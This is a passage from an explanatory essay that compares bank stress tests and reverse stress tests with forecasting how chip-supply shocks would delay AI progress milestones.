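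Sometimes there is also very little data for estimating a probability. Private markets have grown a great deal over two decades, and the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* cites as one reason for the exercise that they "have not been tested by a macroeconomic stress at their current size". Barro counted 60 economic disasters in a century of GDP figures, but there is no similar record of deep recessions hitting a private credit market of today's size, or of an AI industry of today's size losing its supply of chips.

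The Federal Reserve also argued in 2009 that the extra capital would be enough if the economy did worse than expected, and would still make the banks stronger if it didn't. This is a decent argument for some extra capital, but on its own it would justify any amount, because more capital always makes a bank safer. At some point the extra safety isn't worth the cost, and finding that point requires deciding which disasters are too unlikely to prepare for.

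### How supervisors choose the severity

Calling a scenario "severe but plausible" already involves a judgment about its likelihood, because the phrase excludes both common recessions and those that could hardly ever happen. The Bank of England calls its scenario a "tail-risk outcome", which also describes its likelihood without giving a number.

To set the severity, the Bank's staff compared the scenario with the global financial crisis, the shocks of the 2020s, and the Bank's 2025 test of British banks. In the scenario, British GDP falls by less than in the earlier crises but recovers more slowly, and inflation peaks at about the same level as before. Share prices fall by more than in either crisis, and by about as much as in the 2025 test. The staff therefore based some variables on past crises, but based others partly on an earlier test whose severity was also a matter of judgement.

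History gives only a loose idea of how likely such a scenario is. The 9.1% loan losses in the 2009 test were worse than anything in a record of about 88 years. A rate of roughly once a century would fit that record, but so would rates twice as high or half as high. If losses that bad had a rate of 2% a year, the chance of seeing none in 88 years would be $e^{-0.02 \times 88}$, or 17%. At 0.5% a year it would be 64%. The record is too short to distinguish reliably between these rates, although one is four times the other. This would be a serious problem for the calculations of the previous section, because the average delay from shocks is proportional to the rate. A supervisor can tolerate the uncertainty, because they only have to judge that the scenario is rare but not absurd.

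The variables also need to be judged together, not just one at a time. Suppose a crash in house prices and a crash in share prices each have a 4% chance of happening in any year. If they were unrelated, both would happen in the same year about once every 625 years. If the same recessions always caused both, they would happen together once every 25 years on average. A scenario that combines several record-breaking falls may therefore be much less plausible than any one of them, unless they have a common cause. This is one reason to begin with a story, such as a breakdown in trade, and derive the variables from it.

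The Fed doesn't try to keep its scenario equally likely from year to year. Unemployment reached 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but it started from 4.1% in the first and 4.5% in the second, so the assumed rise was larger when the economy was healthier. The Fed calls this design countercyclical. If the rise were the same every year, the test would assume the lowest peak in unemployment at the height of a boom, when banks may be taking the most risk. But a jump to 10% is presumably less likely when unemployment is very low than when it is already rising, so it would be wrong to treat the annual scenario as an event of fixed likelihood, such as the worst recession in 50 years.

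Current events also bring judgements about likelihood into the choice of scenario. A war in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies for months before the Bank of England published its scenario, and in July the Bank judged that several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. These events probably influenced what its staff considered plausible. Supervisors therefore risk preparing for a worse version of whatever is in the news. A scenario can also be too mild, and some banks have failed soon after passing a test.

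Alternative Credit Investor's *BoE faces balancing act over “severe” private credit stress test* (2026) reports that many people in the industry have called the British scenario "exceptionally severe", and that some fear badly explained results could hold back the growth of private markets. Settling whether the scenario is too severe seems to require some view of how often such events happen. So the argument about probability continues as an argument about whether to take the scenario seriously. People who disagree about that can still agree on what the scenario would do.

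One alternative is a reverse stress test, like the one the European Central Bank ran in 2026. A forecaster who prefers to fix the shock can base its severity on how long the damage would take to repair. For example, other chipmakers would need an estimated 20 months to catch up with Taiwan's leading producer. A forecaster could use that figure to set the length of a chip-supply scenario, though not its probability.

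## A fixed chip-supply shock run through a model of AI progress

The bank procedure works almost the same way for AI. A forecaster fixes a scenario, such as a cut in deliveries of new chips, and translates it into the amount of compute available over time. A model of AI progress replaces the loan-loss models and produces the date of a milestone instead of a CET1 ratio. The model is the weak point because nobody has seen a leading AI lab lose most of its chip supply.

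*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents the simplest published model for simulating a chip-supply shock. The model forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. The paper projects how the time horizon would grow if compute growth slowed.

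### Why time horizons would track compute

A growth rate here means the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or 1.10. The growth rate of a product is then the sum of the growth rates of its parts. The derivation has three steps:

1. The time horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ times software efficiency $S$. If the relation is a power law, $Y \propto (SC)^\gamma$, then $g_Y = \gamma(g_C + g_S)$.
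2. Labs improve their software by running experiments, so $dS/dt \propto S^{1-\beta}X^\lambda$. Here $X$ is the compute they spend on experiments, $\beta$ again captures how much harder ideas get to find, and $\lambda$ captures how much extra experiments help. Dividing by $S$ gives $g_S \propto X^\lambda/S^\beta$. This stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means $g_S = (\lambda/\beta)g_X$.
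3. If labs split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts grow at the same rate $g$ as the total.

Putting these together,

$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \dfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$

Everything in front of $g$ is constant, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth halves too. (Software takes some months to settle into its new rate, a lag that the paper ignores.)

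Whitfill and colleagues support the power law by arguing that because $g_Y$ and $g$ were both steady from 2019 to 2025, $\gamma$ must have been steady as well. But the two trends would look the same if something else had driven the time horizon, such as steady growth in the number of researchers. The causal claim depends on the second step, in which experiment compute is the only input to better software. The model includes no researchers, human or artificial, so a software-driven takeoff can't happen in it, as the paper acknowledges. When an appendix adds human researchers, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

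### The test on Llama and Qwen

If $\gamma$ is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. They mostly inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also used METR's tasks, though with less care than METR usually takes.

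The 30 data points covered a roughly ten-thousand-fold range of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which uses the extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%, and allowing the line to bend raised it to 97%.

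The paper calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems fair for the first step of the derivation. The second step, which matters more for a takeoff forecast, is about how labs find better algorithms. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about that step.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

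The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress needed to reach it falls in the slow period. If the line bends the way results from the largest models weakly suggest, the delays are much longer, with one-week tasks at 50% delayed by seven years rather than two.

OpenAI's projection describes a lasting slowdown, in which the delay keeps growing until the milestone is reached. A temporary shock also opens a gap between the actual path and the original one, but the gap stops growing once supply recovers.

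### A 70% cut for 18 months

Suppose, for illustration, that installed compute normally triples every year and that an event cuts deliveries of new chips by 70% for 18 months. A lab that starts the year with 100 units of compute would normally add 200. During the cut, it adds 60 and ends the year with 160, which is 1.6-fold growth. The growth rate drops from $g_0 = \ln 3 = 1.10$ to $g_s = \ln 1.6 = 0.47$, which is 43% of normal.

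While the shock lasts, the logarithm of compute falls behind by $g_0 - g_s$ every year. After $T$ years the shortfall is $T(g_0 - g_s)$. If the event also destroys a fraction $q$ of the installed compute, the shortfall grows by $\ln[1/(1-q)]$. Afterwards compute grows at the old rate again, so making up the shortfall takes

$D = T\left(1 - \dfrac{g_s}{g_0}\right) + \dfrac{\ln[1/(1-q)]}{g_0}$

(Here $T$ is the length of the shock, not research taste.) Because time horizons and compute grow in proportion, $D$ is also the delay to any milestone far enough ahead. The constant in front of $g$ cancels, so the forecaster needs to know that time horizons respond proportionally to compute, but not how strongly.

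With no damage to installed chips, the delay is 1.5 × 0.57 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. If 10% of installed chips are destroyed, the delay rises to 0.95 years. Milestones due within about eight months of the shock's start slip by less, because they arrive before the full delay has accumulated. For example, a milestone due three months after the start would arrive after seven months.

Is tripling still the right growth rate? The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but Li, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, published in November 2026, put the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. The leading labs have grown faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tripling is thus a bit high for the world and probably low for a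 leading lab, but the delay hardly depends on it:

| Normal growth per year | Growth during the shock | Delay, nothing destroyed | Delay, 10% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 1.48-fold | 0.88 years | 0.99 years |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.86 years | 0.95 years |
| 4-fold | 1.9-fold | 0.81 years | 0.88 years |

The delay depends more on what "70%" means. The calculation above assumes that after the first year buyers scale their plans down to fit the smaller stock they now have. If they kept ordering to the original plan and received 30% of it throughout, the delay would be 0.76 years. If the surviving factories couldn't expand, and deliveries stayed at 30% of their level just before the shock, it would be 1.13 years. A chip scenario should therefore specify the whole path of deliveries, not just a percentage.

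### Cutting supply and destroying chips

After 18 months of the 70% cut, the lab has 39% of the compute it would otherwise have had. To create the same shortfall at once, an attacker would have to destroy 61% of the lab's installed chips. A cut in chip supply can therefore set AI back as much as the destruction of most data centres.

This is because compute is growing so fast. When the stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips in use at the end of it are less than a year old, so compute depends mostly on new deliveries. At that rate, losing 10% of the stock sets compute back only five weeks. If compute grew by 20% a year, the same loss would set it back seven months.

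Destruction also takes time to have its full effect. Trained models and better algorithms survive if there are copies elsewhere. A lab that suddenly loses half its chips still has its best model, though it can run fewer copies. It falls behind over the following months, as it trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments than it had planned.

The formula leaves out two responses that would probably shorten the delay. First, chip purchases might catch up after the shock, as chipmakers work through a backlog of orders and buyers spend the money they saved. Second, a lab could buy some of the existing AI compute, or a government could requisition it, since much of the world's supply is outside the top labs, as Epoch AI points out. A lab with 10% of the world's compute would need about 26% to get back onto its old path by the end of the shock. That is a large increase, but a government that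 regards AI as part of a war effort could conceivably arrange it. But investors might also lose confidence and order fewer chips even after the factories reopen, which would make the delay longer.

### Time horizons have outgrown compute

The proportional model fitted the data up to 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that pace they would reach one month, or about 167 working hours, around September 2027. This can only be roughly compared with the earlier forecasts because the tasks changed, but it is well before the 2029 and 2033 dates they gave, and before the compute slowdown that was supposed to cause the delay.

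If time horizons still grew in proportion to compute, compute growth should have sped up as well. In the older OpenAI data the two trends had nearly the same slope, so a tenfold yearly rise in time horizons would need a roughly tenfold yearly rise in compute. Spending on compute is growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x*). Compute grows somewhat faster than spending because chips get cheaper, but not nearly tenfold a year.

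According to Tom Davidson, labour growth has accelerated because AI now does a good deal of the research, while compute growth hasn't. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, that more researchers hardly help without more chips. It doesn't rule out bottlenecks that take effect later, which Davidson always found more plausible. The speed-up figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

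Other explanations still treat compute as the main driver of progress. The online post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026 and attributed the pace to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. Labs had been spending a rising share of their compute on it, which they can't do forever, so the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each lab had one such jump, which looks more like labs adopting the same training method at different times than like AI speeding up research.

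The result of the stress test depends on which explanation is right. If a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the fixed proportions in the third step temporarily stopped holding, but the long-run tie to compute and the delay of about ten months could still hold. If AI labour caused it, some of today's growth would continue without new chips. A crude bound assumes that all growth above the old rate of one doubling every seven months is independent of compute. Compute then accounts for 3.6/7, or 51%, of current growth, and the same 70% cut causes a delay of 0.44 years instead of 0.86.

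### What pretraining loss adds

A recent change in pretraining loss seems at first to point the same way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. From these figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a METR colleague calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute makes loss fall ever more slowly, so either OpenAI suddenly put much more compute into pretraining, or it learned to use compute much better.

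gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and drew on compute it already had. On this account, progress still depends on compute, but with a long and irregular lag. In a chip shortage, a lab with unused compute and untried ideas would therefore have something like a bank's capital buffer, and could keep improving its models for months after deliveries stopped.

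The loss figures are also a poor guide to time horizons. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training. Since then, the loss data has shown a break that doesn't appear in two broad indices of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs.

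In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate pretraining gains from other gains in open-weight models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models. If the leading labs are similar, which is uncertain, a chip shortage that froze pretraining would leave around half of their progress intact. This is an argument against treating pretraining as the whole of AI progress, but the remaining progress also uses chips, so a shortage could still slow it.

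### If software drives the takeoff

A complete halt in new chips eventually brings progress close to a standstill in the proportional model. It doesn't have to in the AI Futures Model, because AI researchers get better at choosing experiments as their software improves, even on the same hardware. The improvement accelerates if $m$, which measures how fast this taste in experiments rises with effective compute, is larger than $\beta$.

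A small calculation with that model's equation for software shows how much this matters. Suppose AI has just taken over the research, and the milestone is five doublings of research taste away. Compute normally triples every year, the rate of experiments rises in proportion to compute, and with compute frozen the first doubling would take four months. In both cases $\beta$ has its December 2025 median of 0.315. One case uses the median $m$ of 0.248. The other uses 0.4, an invented value that is high enough for a software-driven takeoff. The table gives the months until the milestone when the shock begins at the moment of automation:

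| Case | Normal supply | 70% cut in new chips | No new chips at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ($m = 0.248$) | 12.2 | 17.6 | 30.1 |
| Software-driven ($m = 0.4$) | 8.1 | 10.8 | 15.2 |

The 70% cut adds 5.4 months in the median case and 2.7 months in the software-driven one. The proportional model would add ten months in either, so even the median case is much less sensitive to chips than that model. But chips still matter in a software-driven takeoff, which takes almost twice as long with no deliveries at all.

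The shock's effect also depends on its timing. Before AI takes over the research, growing compute accounts for more of the progress, so the ten-month estimate is more accurate. If an 18-month cut began in January 2027, a milestone due that September would slip to about July 2028. A shock that ended before automation would mostly delay the start of the takeoff without changing its length, while a shock during the takeoff would lengthen it and give governments more time to react.

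The table may understate how much an automated lab needs chips. The lab's AI researchers are programs that run on chips, so a shortage limits the workforce as well as the experiments. Better efficiency offsets part of this. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Some algorithms also show their value only in very large training runs, and a lab that can't expand may never discover them. Davidson concludes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this counts against a software-driven takeoff, but probably not by much, given how companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress.

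The same shock thus causes a delay of between under three months and ten months, depending on how research is assumed to depend on compute. Forecasts that assume an uninterrupted supply of chips can easily hide this disagreement, because quite different models can be tuned to give the same date. Most of the evidence that would settle the disagreement is inside the labs. Davidson asks them to publish data on how the gains from their algorithms change with the size of the training run. Records of how much they learned in periods when their compute barely grew would also help.

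## The case for starting from failure: reverse stress tests

The 70% cut in chip deliveries was arbitrary. A forecaster could as easily have picked 50% or 90%, and nothing in the calculation shows that a chip shortage is the shock most worth worrying about. In a reverse stress test, the tester first defines what would count as failure and then looks for shocks that would cause it.

### How a reverse stress test works

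According to the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), part of the international guidelines for bank supervision, a reverse stress test is "the process of assessing a pre-defined adverse outcome for an institution" and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. The outcome might be insolvency, a breach of the legal capital ratios, or illiquidity, which means running out of cash to pay debts as they fall due. The work has six steps:

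1. Name the failure.
2. Set the failure threshold.
3. Search for scenarios that reach it.
4. Trace how each scenario causes the failure.
5. Judge which scenarios are plausible.
6. Decide what to change.

The invented bank from the section on supervisors' stress tests has $12 billion of capital, earns $5 billion over the period, and has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion. Its owners might define failure as a CET1 ratio below the American minimum of 4.5%. The bank reaches that threshold when $12 + 5 - L = 4.5$, where $L$ is its losses in billions of dollars, so the losses would have to be $12.5 billion. This calculation works back from the ratio to the losses, whereas the ordinary stress test started from loss rates and arrived at a ratio of 7%.

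The search then looks for ways to get there. Three of them are:

| Scenario | Mortgage losses | Business loan losses | Income | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing crash | 11.1% | 6% | $5 billion | 4.5% |
| Business slump | 8% | 10.2% | $5 billion | 4.5% |
| Squeeze on income | 8% | 6% | $2.5 billion | 4.5% |

The third scenario has the same loan losses as the original stress test, which the bank passed comfortably, but this time the bank fails because its income halves. This could happen if interest rates rose and the bank paid 0.75 percentage points more on its $168 billion of borrowing for two years, while its customers kept paying fixed rates. That sounds less far-fetched than a tenth of all business lending going bad, although it has to happen during a recession. The bank could respond by borrowing at fixed rates for longer, which it might never have considered if it had looked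 only at loan losses.

### From a discussion paper to a legal duty

Reverse stress tests predate the financial crisis. *Stress testing* (Brough, 2008), a presentation by an official of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, cites a 2005 FSA discussion paper that described them as a way to explore a firm's "point of failure". Few banks took up the idea. Most senior managers saw little value in analysing an event with only a remote chance of happening, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009). Scenarios that banks called "severe" typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings.

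In August 2008, *Containing Systemic Risk*, a report by the industry group CRMPG III, made the case again. It pointed out that people can dismiss an ordinary stress test by calling its scenario unrealistic. It suggested assuming that a firm has lost several billion dollars in a short time, then working backwards from the firm's actual investments to find out how it happened. If the assumed loss was big enough, the answer would almost certainly involve trouble spreading between firms, which ordinary tests tended to leave out.

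The FSA proposed making reverse stress tests compulsory. *FSA plans reverse stress tests* reported that the regulator thought British firms' existing stress tests were too weak to prevent another Northern Rock, the mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007. Many of those tests assumed that a disruption would be short, though markets had already been in trouble for a year. In May 2009 the Basel Committee told banks everywhere to find out "what scenarios could challenge the viability of the bank".

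The British rule took effect on 14 December 2010. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010) requires a firm to "test its business plan to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable, assess how likely they are, and act if the risk is unacceptably high. The FSA's successor kept the duty (PRA, 2023). The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced its 2009 document, and the EBA's *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018) gave banks across the European Union detailed guidance and a common vocabulary.

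British rules define failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and it can no longer do business, rather than by a simple capital ratio. The PRA Rulebook warns that this can happen "well before the firm's financial resources are exhausted". The Financial Services Authority's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) gave firms three possible starting points: a cause, such as heavy lending to a sector that markets now distrust; a consequence, such as other firms refusing to deal with them; or an impact, such as revenue drying up. A scenario counted only if the firm would still fail after using every remedy it currently had, so finding one also showed the firm which of its remedies were too weak.

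### The European test of 2026

Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks to run a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk and published the results on 31 July 2026. Each bank had to design a scenario that would lower its CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would approve new support.

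The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the choice of 300 basis points. Among national banking sectors that lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225–250 basis points over the past 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. The ECB wanted a slightly larger fall, but not an excessive one. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

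A fall of this size would be serious for most banks but would not make them fail. The hypothetical bank would drop from 12% to 9%, still twice the American minimum. The ECB thus tested for heavy damage, whereas the British rule requires firms to identify what would put them out of business.

The scenarios varied widely. Common triggers were military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, falling confidence, political instability and cyberattacks, and banks could combine up to five. About a quarter of the scenarios explicitly mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Escalation in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait also came up often. These shares are not probabilities, because the ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its business rather than the most likely one.

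The damage was less varied than the triggers. In most scenarios, capital fell mainly because borrowers defaulted or the bank earned less net interest, which is what it receives on loans minus what it pays for funding. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading income. Military conflict was particularly hard on agriculture, hotels and restaurants, while cyberattacks hit manufacturing and transport.

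Banks also listed the operational problems their scenarios might cause, though these did not count towards the 300 points. Of the 110 banks, 86 named cyberattacks and 57 put them first. Several of the other 24 did include cyberattacks, but on outside infrastructure. Such an attack might bankrupt a borrower, for example, and these banks counted the result as a loan loss.

The ECB judged that most banks had made sensible estimates of how political events would lead to capital losses, but it found many weaknesses. Some banks used crude methods to size the shocks. In some scenarios the losses had little connection to the most exposed loans, and in a few cases loan losses moved in the wrong direction. Some banks expected to keep expanding through the downturn. Several projected a large loss of capital with little strain on their cash, although the two have usually occurred together in past crises.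 The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares its cash and easily sold assets with the money it might have to pay out in a stressed month, fell only from 186% to 163%, against a minimum of 100%.

### When only an enormous shock will do

Some banks needed larger shocks than others to reach the target. If a bank reaches it only under an implausibly severe scenario, the ECB says that the bank may have little risk or that its model may not respond enough to the scenario.

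Suppose two banks look equally safe because each reports that unemployment would have to rise by 15 points before it lost three points of CET1. In both banks' models, then, each extra point of unemployment lowers CET1 by 0.2 points. The first bank lends to people with secure jobs and large deposits, and its model is right. The second estimated its model from years in which unemployment barely moved, and its true loss is 0.6 points of CET1 for each point of unemployment. It would lose the three points after unemployment rose by only five, which is less than the rise in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario.

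The size of the shock needed to make a bank fail doesn't show whether the bank is resilient or its model underestimates losses, so a supervisor needs other evidence. The supervisor can run the model on a past recession and compare its estimates with the actual losses, or compare loss estimates for similar loans at different banks. If a bank's mortgages resemble those of other banks but its predicted losses are a third as large, the model is probably at fault. The Basel Committee told supervisors in 2009 to question a bank's methods whenever the effect of a stress test seemed unrealistically low. These checks work less well for a new kind of loan, which may not have existed in a past recession or be offered by other lenders.

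A bank may also need a larger shock for more ordinary reasons. It may have set itself a higher target, or its scenario may miss its weakest loans, in which case everything else has to get much worse.

The chip calculation in the previous section has the same problem. The short delay in the software-driven case could mean that such a takeoff is hard to interrupt, or that the equation understates how much chips matter. Repeating the calculation with larger cuts would not show which is true.

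### Rescue plans that get in each other's way

The ECB also asked what banks would do if their scenarios came true. Where banks quantified the effect, their plans would recover a material share of the lost capital. The weakness is that many banks planned the same responses. About 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, 40% would sell assets, and 22% would raise capital from investors.

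Selling loans can lower the invented bank's capital ratio instead of raising it. After a 300-point fall, the bank has $9 billion of capital and a ratio of 9%. It then sells $20 billion of business loans, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to $80 billion. The sale raises the ratio only if the discount is below 9%. If buyers pay 98% of the loans' value, the bank loses $0.4 billion and its ratio rises to 8.6/80, or 10.75%. If about 44 banks (40% of the 110) are selling at once and buyers pay only 85%, it loses $3 billion and its ratio falls to 6/80, or 7.5%.

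Refusing new loans can also do harm. If one bank does this, it becomes safer and its customers borrow elsewhere. If half of all banks do it, some healthy companies can't replace their old loans and default, which causes losses at the other banks too.

Not every plan has this weakness. About 44% of banks would cut costs and 74% would strengthen their computer systems, and these measures depend little on what other banks do. A supervisor can tell which plans have the weakness because it sees all of them, which no single bank does. The Financial Services Authority intended to compare firms in a similar way, to find one event that would bring down many of them, such as the failure of a shared service provider. In the ECB's exercise, 44 banks named disruption at outside providers.

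Basel's 2009 principles had already warned banks that many institutions might attempt the same remedy at once. The banks may still have had little reason to deal with this problem, because each was describing its own rescue and could do little about a crowded market except hold more capital beforehand.

### Why start from the failure?

A fixed scenario shows how a system copes with that scenario and perhaps with others like it. Pritsker (2012), in *Enhanced Stress Testing and Financial Stability*, objected that American tests had made banks resilient to one or a few recessions but left it unclear how far that resilience extended. A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the scenarios that would cause it, so a supervisor doesn't have to guess them in advance. A bank that lends to office developers will identify a property crash and a credit card lender will identify mass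 unemployment, so no single scenario could have exposed the weak points of all 110 European banks.

The search can also begin without a shock rate, which matters most where there are no records from which to estimate one. The Basel Committee recommended reverse stress tests particularly for new products and markets that had never been through a period of stress, and for businesses where the usual models showed unusually good returns for the risk. Before 2008, complex mortgage securities fitted both descriptions. Without estimating the probability of a housing crash, a bank holding a lot of them could have asked what would produce widespread losses on them, and whether its hedges would still work when nobody was trading.

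Likelihood matters later, when someone has to choose among the failing scenarios, but even then a rough comparison may be enough. The FSA let firms rank their scenarios instead of giving each a probability. Some rankings require no data. A scenario that requires both a housing crash and a trade war can't be more likely than the housing crash alone, whatever the rate of either. Most comparisons are harder, but they are still often easier than deciding whether a disaster's rate is 0.5% or 2% a year.

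A ranking alone isn't always enough to decide whether to act. Under the British rule, firms must act when the risk of failure is unacceptably high, but even the top-ranked scenario could be very unlikely. A firm can adopt a cheap remedy without estimating the absolute risk, but it needs some idea of that risk to justify an expensive one.

Reverse stress tests also make banks harder to compare than tests with a shared scenario do. In the ECB's exercise, every bank modelled a loss close to its target, so the losses don't show which bank is strongest. The ECB accepted this because it wanted to see how well banks understood their own risks. It will not use the results to adjust the extra capital it advises banks to hold, although poor analysis could affect a bank's binding capital requirement.

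How well this works in practice is less certain. Basel reported in 2009 that some banks had successfully used reverse stress tests to find dangerous concentrations of risk, but this was the banks' own account. The ECB's results show that banks can produce varied and mostly sensible scenarios, but not that any bank discovered a danger it hadn't known about.

### Too many scenarios, an arbitrary threshold and a limited search

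The bank in the example reached 4.5% in three ways, but there are infinitely many others, since any mix of losses totaling $12.5 billion would do it. A list of everything that could go wrong would not help a board much. The FSA's approach was to start with a wide set of scenarios, drop the implausible ones, and study the few that threaten the firm most. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) instead uses a mathematical method to select the most plausible failing scenario, along with others that are nearly as likely.

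The number of scenarios is also less of a problem than it looks, because many of them cause losses in the same way. European banks imagined wars, sanctions, blocked shipping lanes and cyberattacks, but the capital they lost in these scenarios went mostly through bad loans or lower net interest income. A bank with more capital, or less exposure to a fragile industry, is safer in all the scenarios that work through the same channel, without having to know which one will happen.

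The threshold is harder to defend, because somebody has to choose it and the choice changes the answer. For the invented bank, with income held at $5 billion:

| Definition of failure | CET1 ratio | Losses needed | Share of all loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 300 basis points | 9% | $8 billion | 5.7% |
| Legal minimum plus a buffer of 2.5 points | 7% | $10 billion | 7.1% |
| Legal minimum | 4.5% | $12.5 billion | 8.9% |
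| No capital left | 0% | $17 billion | 12.1% |

In the American test of 2009, banks' loans lost 9.1% of their value. The same loss rate would take this bank past the first three thresholds but not the fourth, so its owners could call it either failing or solvent, depending on the threshold they chose. Small differences in wording matter too. Hurlin and colleagues set out to match the ECB's 300 basis points, but their formula lowers the ratio by 3% of its value instead of three percentage points. That would lower a 12% ratio to 11.64%, a fall of only 36 basis points, which a fairly ordinary bad year could cause.

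The best remedy is to publish results for several thresholds, as in the table. Readers who disagree about what counts as failure can then find the row that fits their definition, and a sudden jump between rows would also be informative. This works for capital ratios but less well for the British definition, because nobody knows in advance the ratio at which a bank's creditors will panic.

The hardest objection to answer is that a search can find only what the model, or the people running it, can represent. If a bank's model has no link between a cyberattack and loan losses, the search will never find a cyberattack that makes the bank fail. People have blind spots too. Before 2008, bank boards often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible. The banks that included a Middle East conflict in their scenarios in 2026 may have found their greatest vulnerability, or they may have chosen the conflict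 because it was in the news.

Regulators have tried to widen the search by using people's judgment as well as models. The FSA wanted every scenario described in words before anyone attached numbers, and the ECB's separate question about operational problems picked up cyber risks that the capital target would have missed. Comparing 110 searches also helps, because one bank may find a scenario that another missed. None of these methods will find a danger that nobody has thought of, but neither will a list of shock rates or a fixed scenario.

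A forecaster who searches a model of AI progress faces a similar limit. The AI Futures Model has no term for a financial crisis, so a search of its inputs could at most return a cut in compute. The forecaster would then have to work out what might cause the cut.

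## Which shocks would overturn a takeoff forecast

A forecast fails when its conclusion no longer holds, so the failure threshold depends on what people use the forecast for. In November the AI Futures Project concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. If it would otherwise arrive in September 2027, a shock that causes a four-month delay pushes it into 2028 and makes the conclusion wrong. Someone planning a new government agency could tolerate that delay, but might have to start again if the date moved by two years. Both thresholds are worth testing. The test results are only illustrative, because they come from putting round numbers through the simple model in which AI progress follows compute.

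### A safety plan fails in the other direction

A safety plan, such as a programme to develop reliable ways of monitoring AI systems, fails when it has too little time. Suppose a plan needs 18 months and the forecast leaves it 24. A chip shortage that delays AI would give the plan more time, provided its funding lasts, but a shock that speeds AI up could leave it with less than the 18 months it needs.

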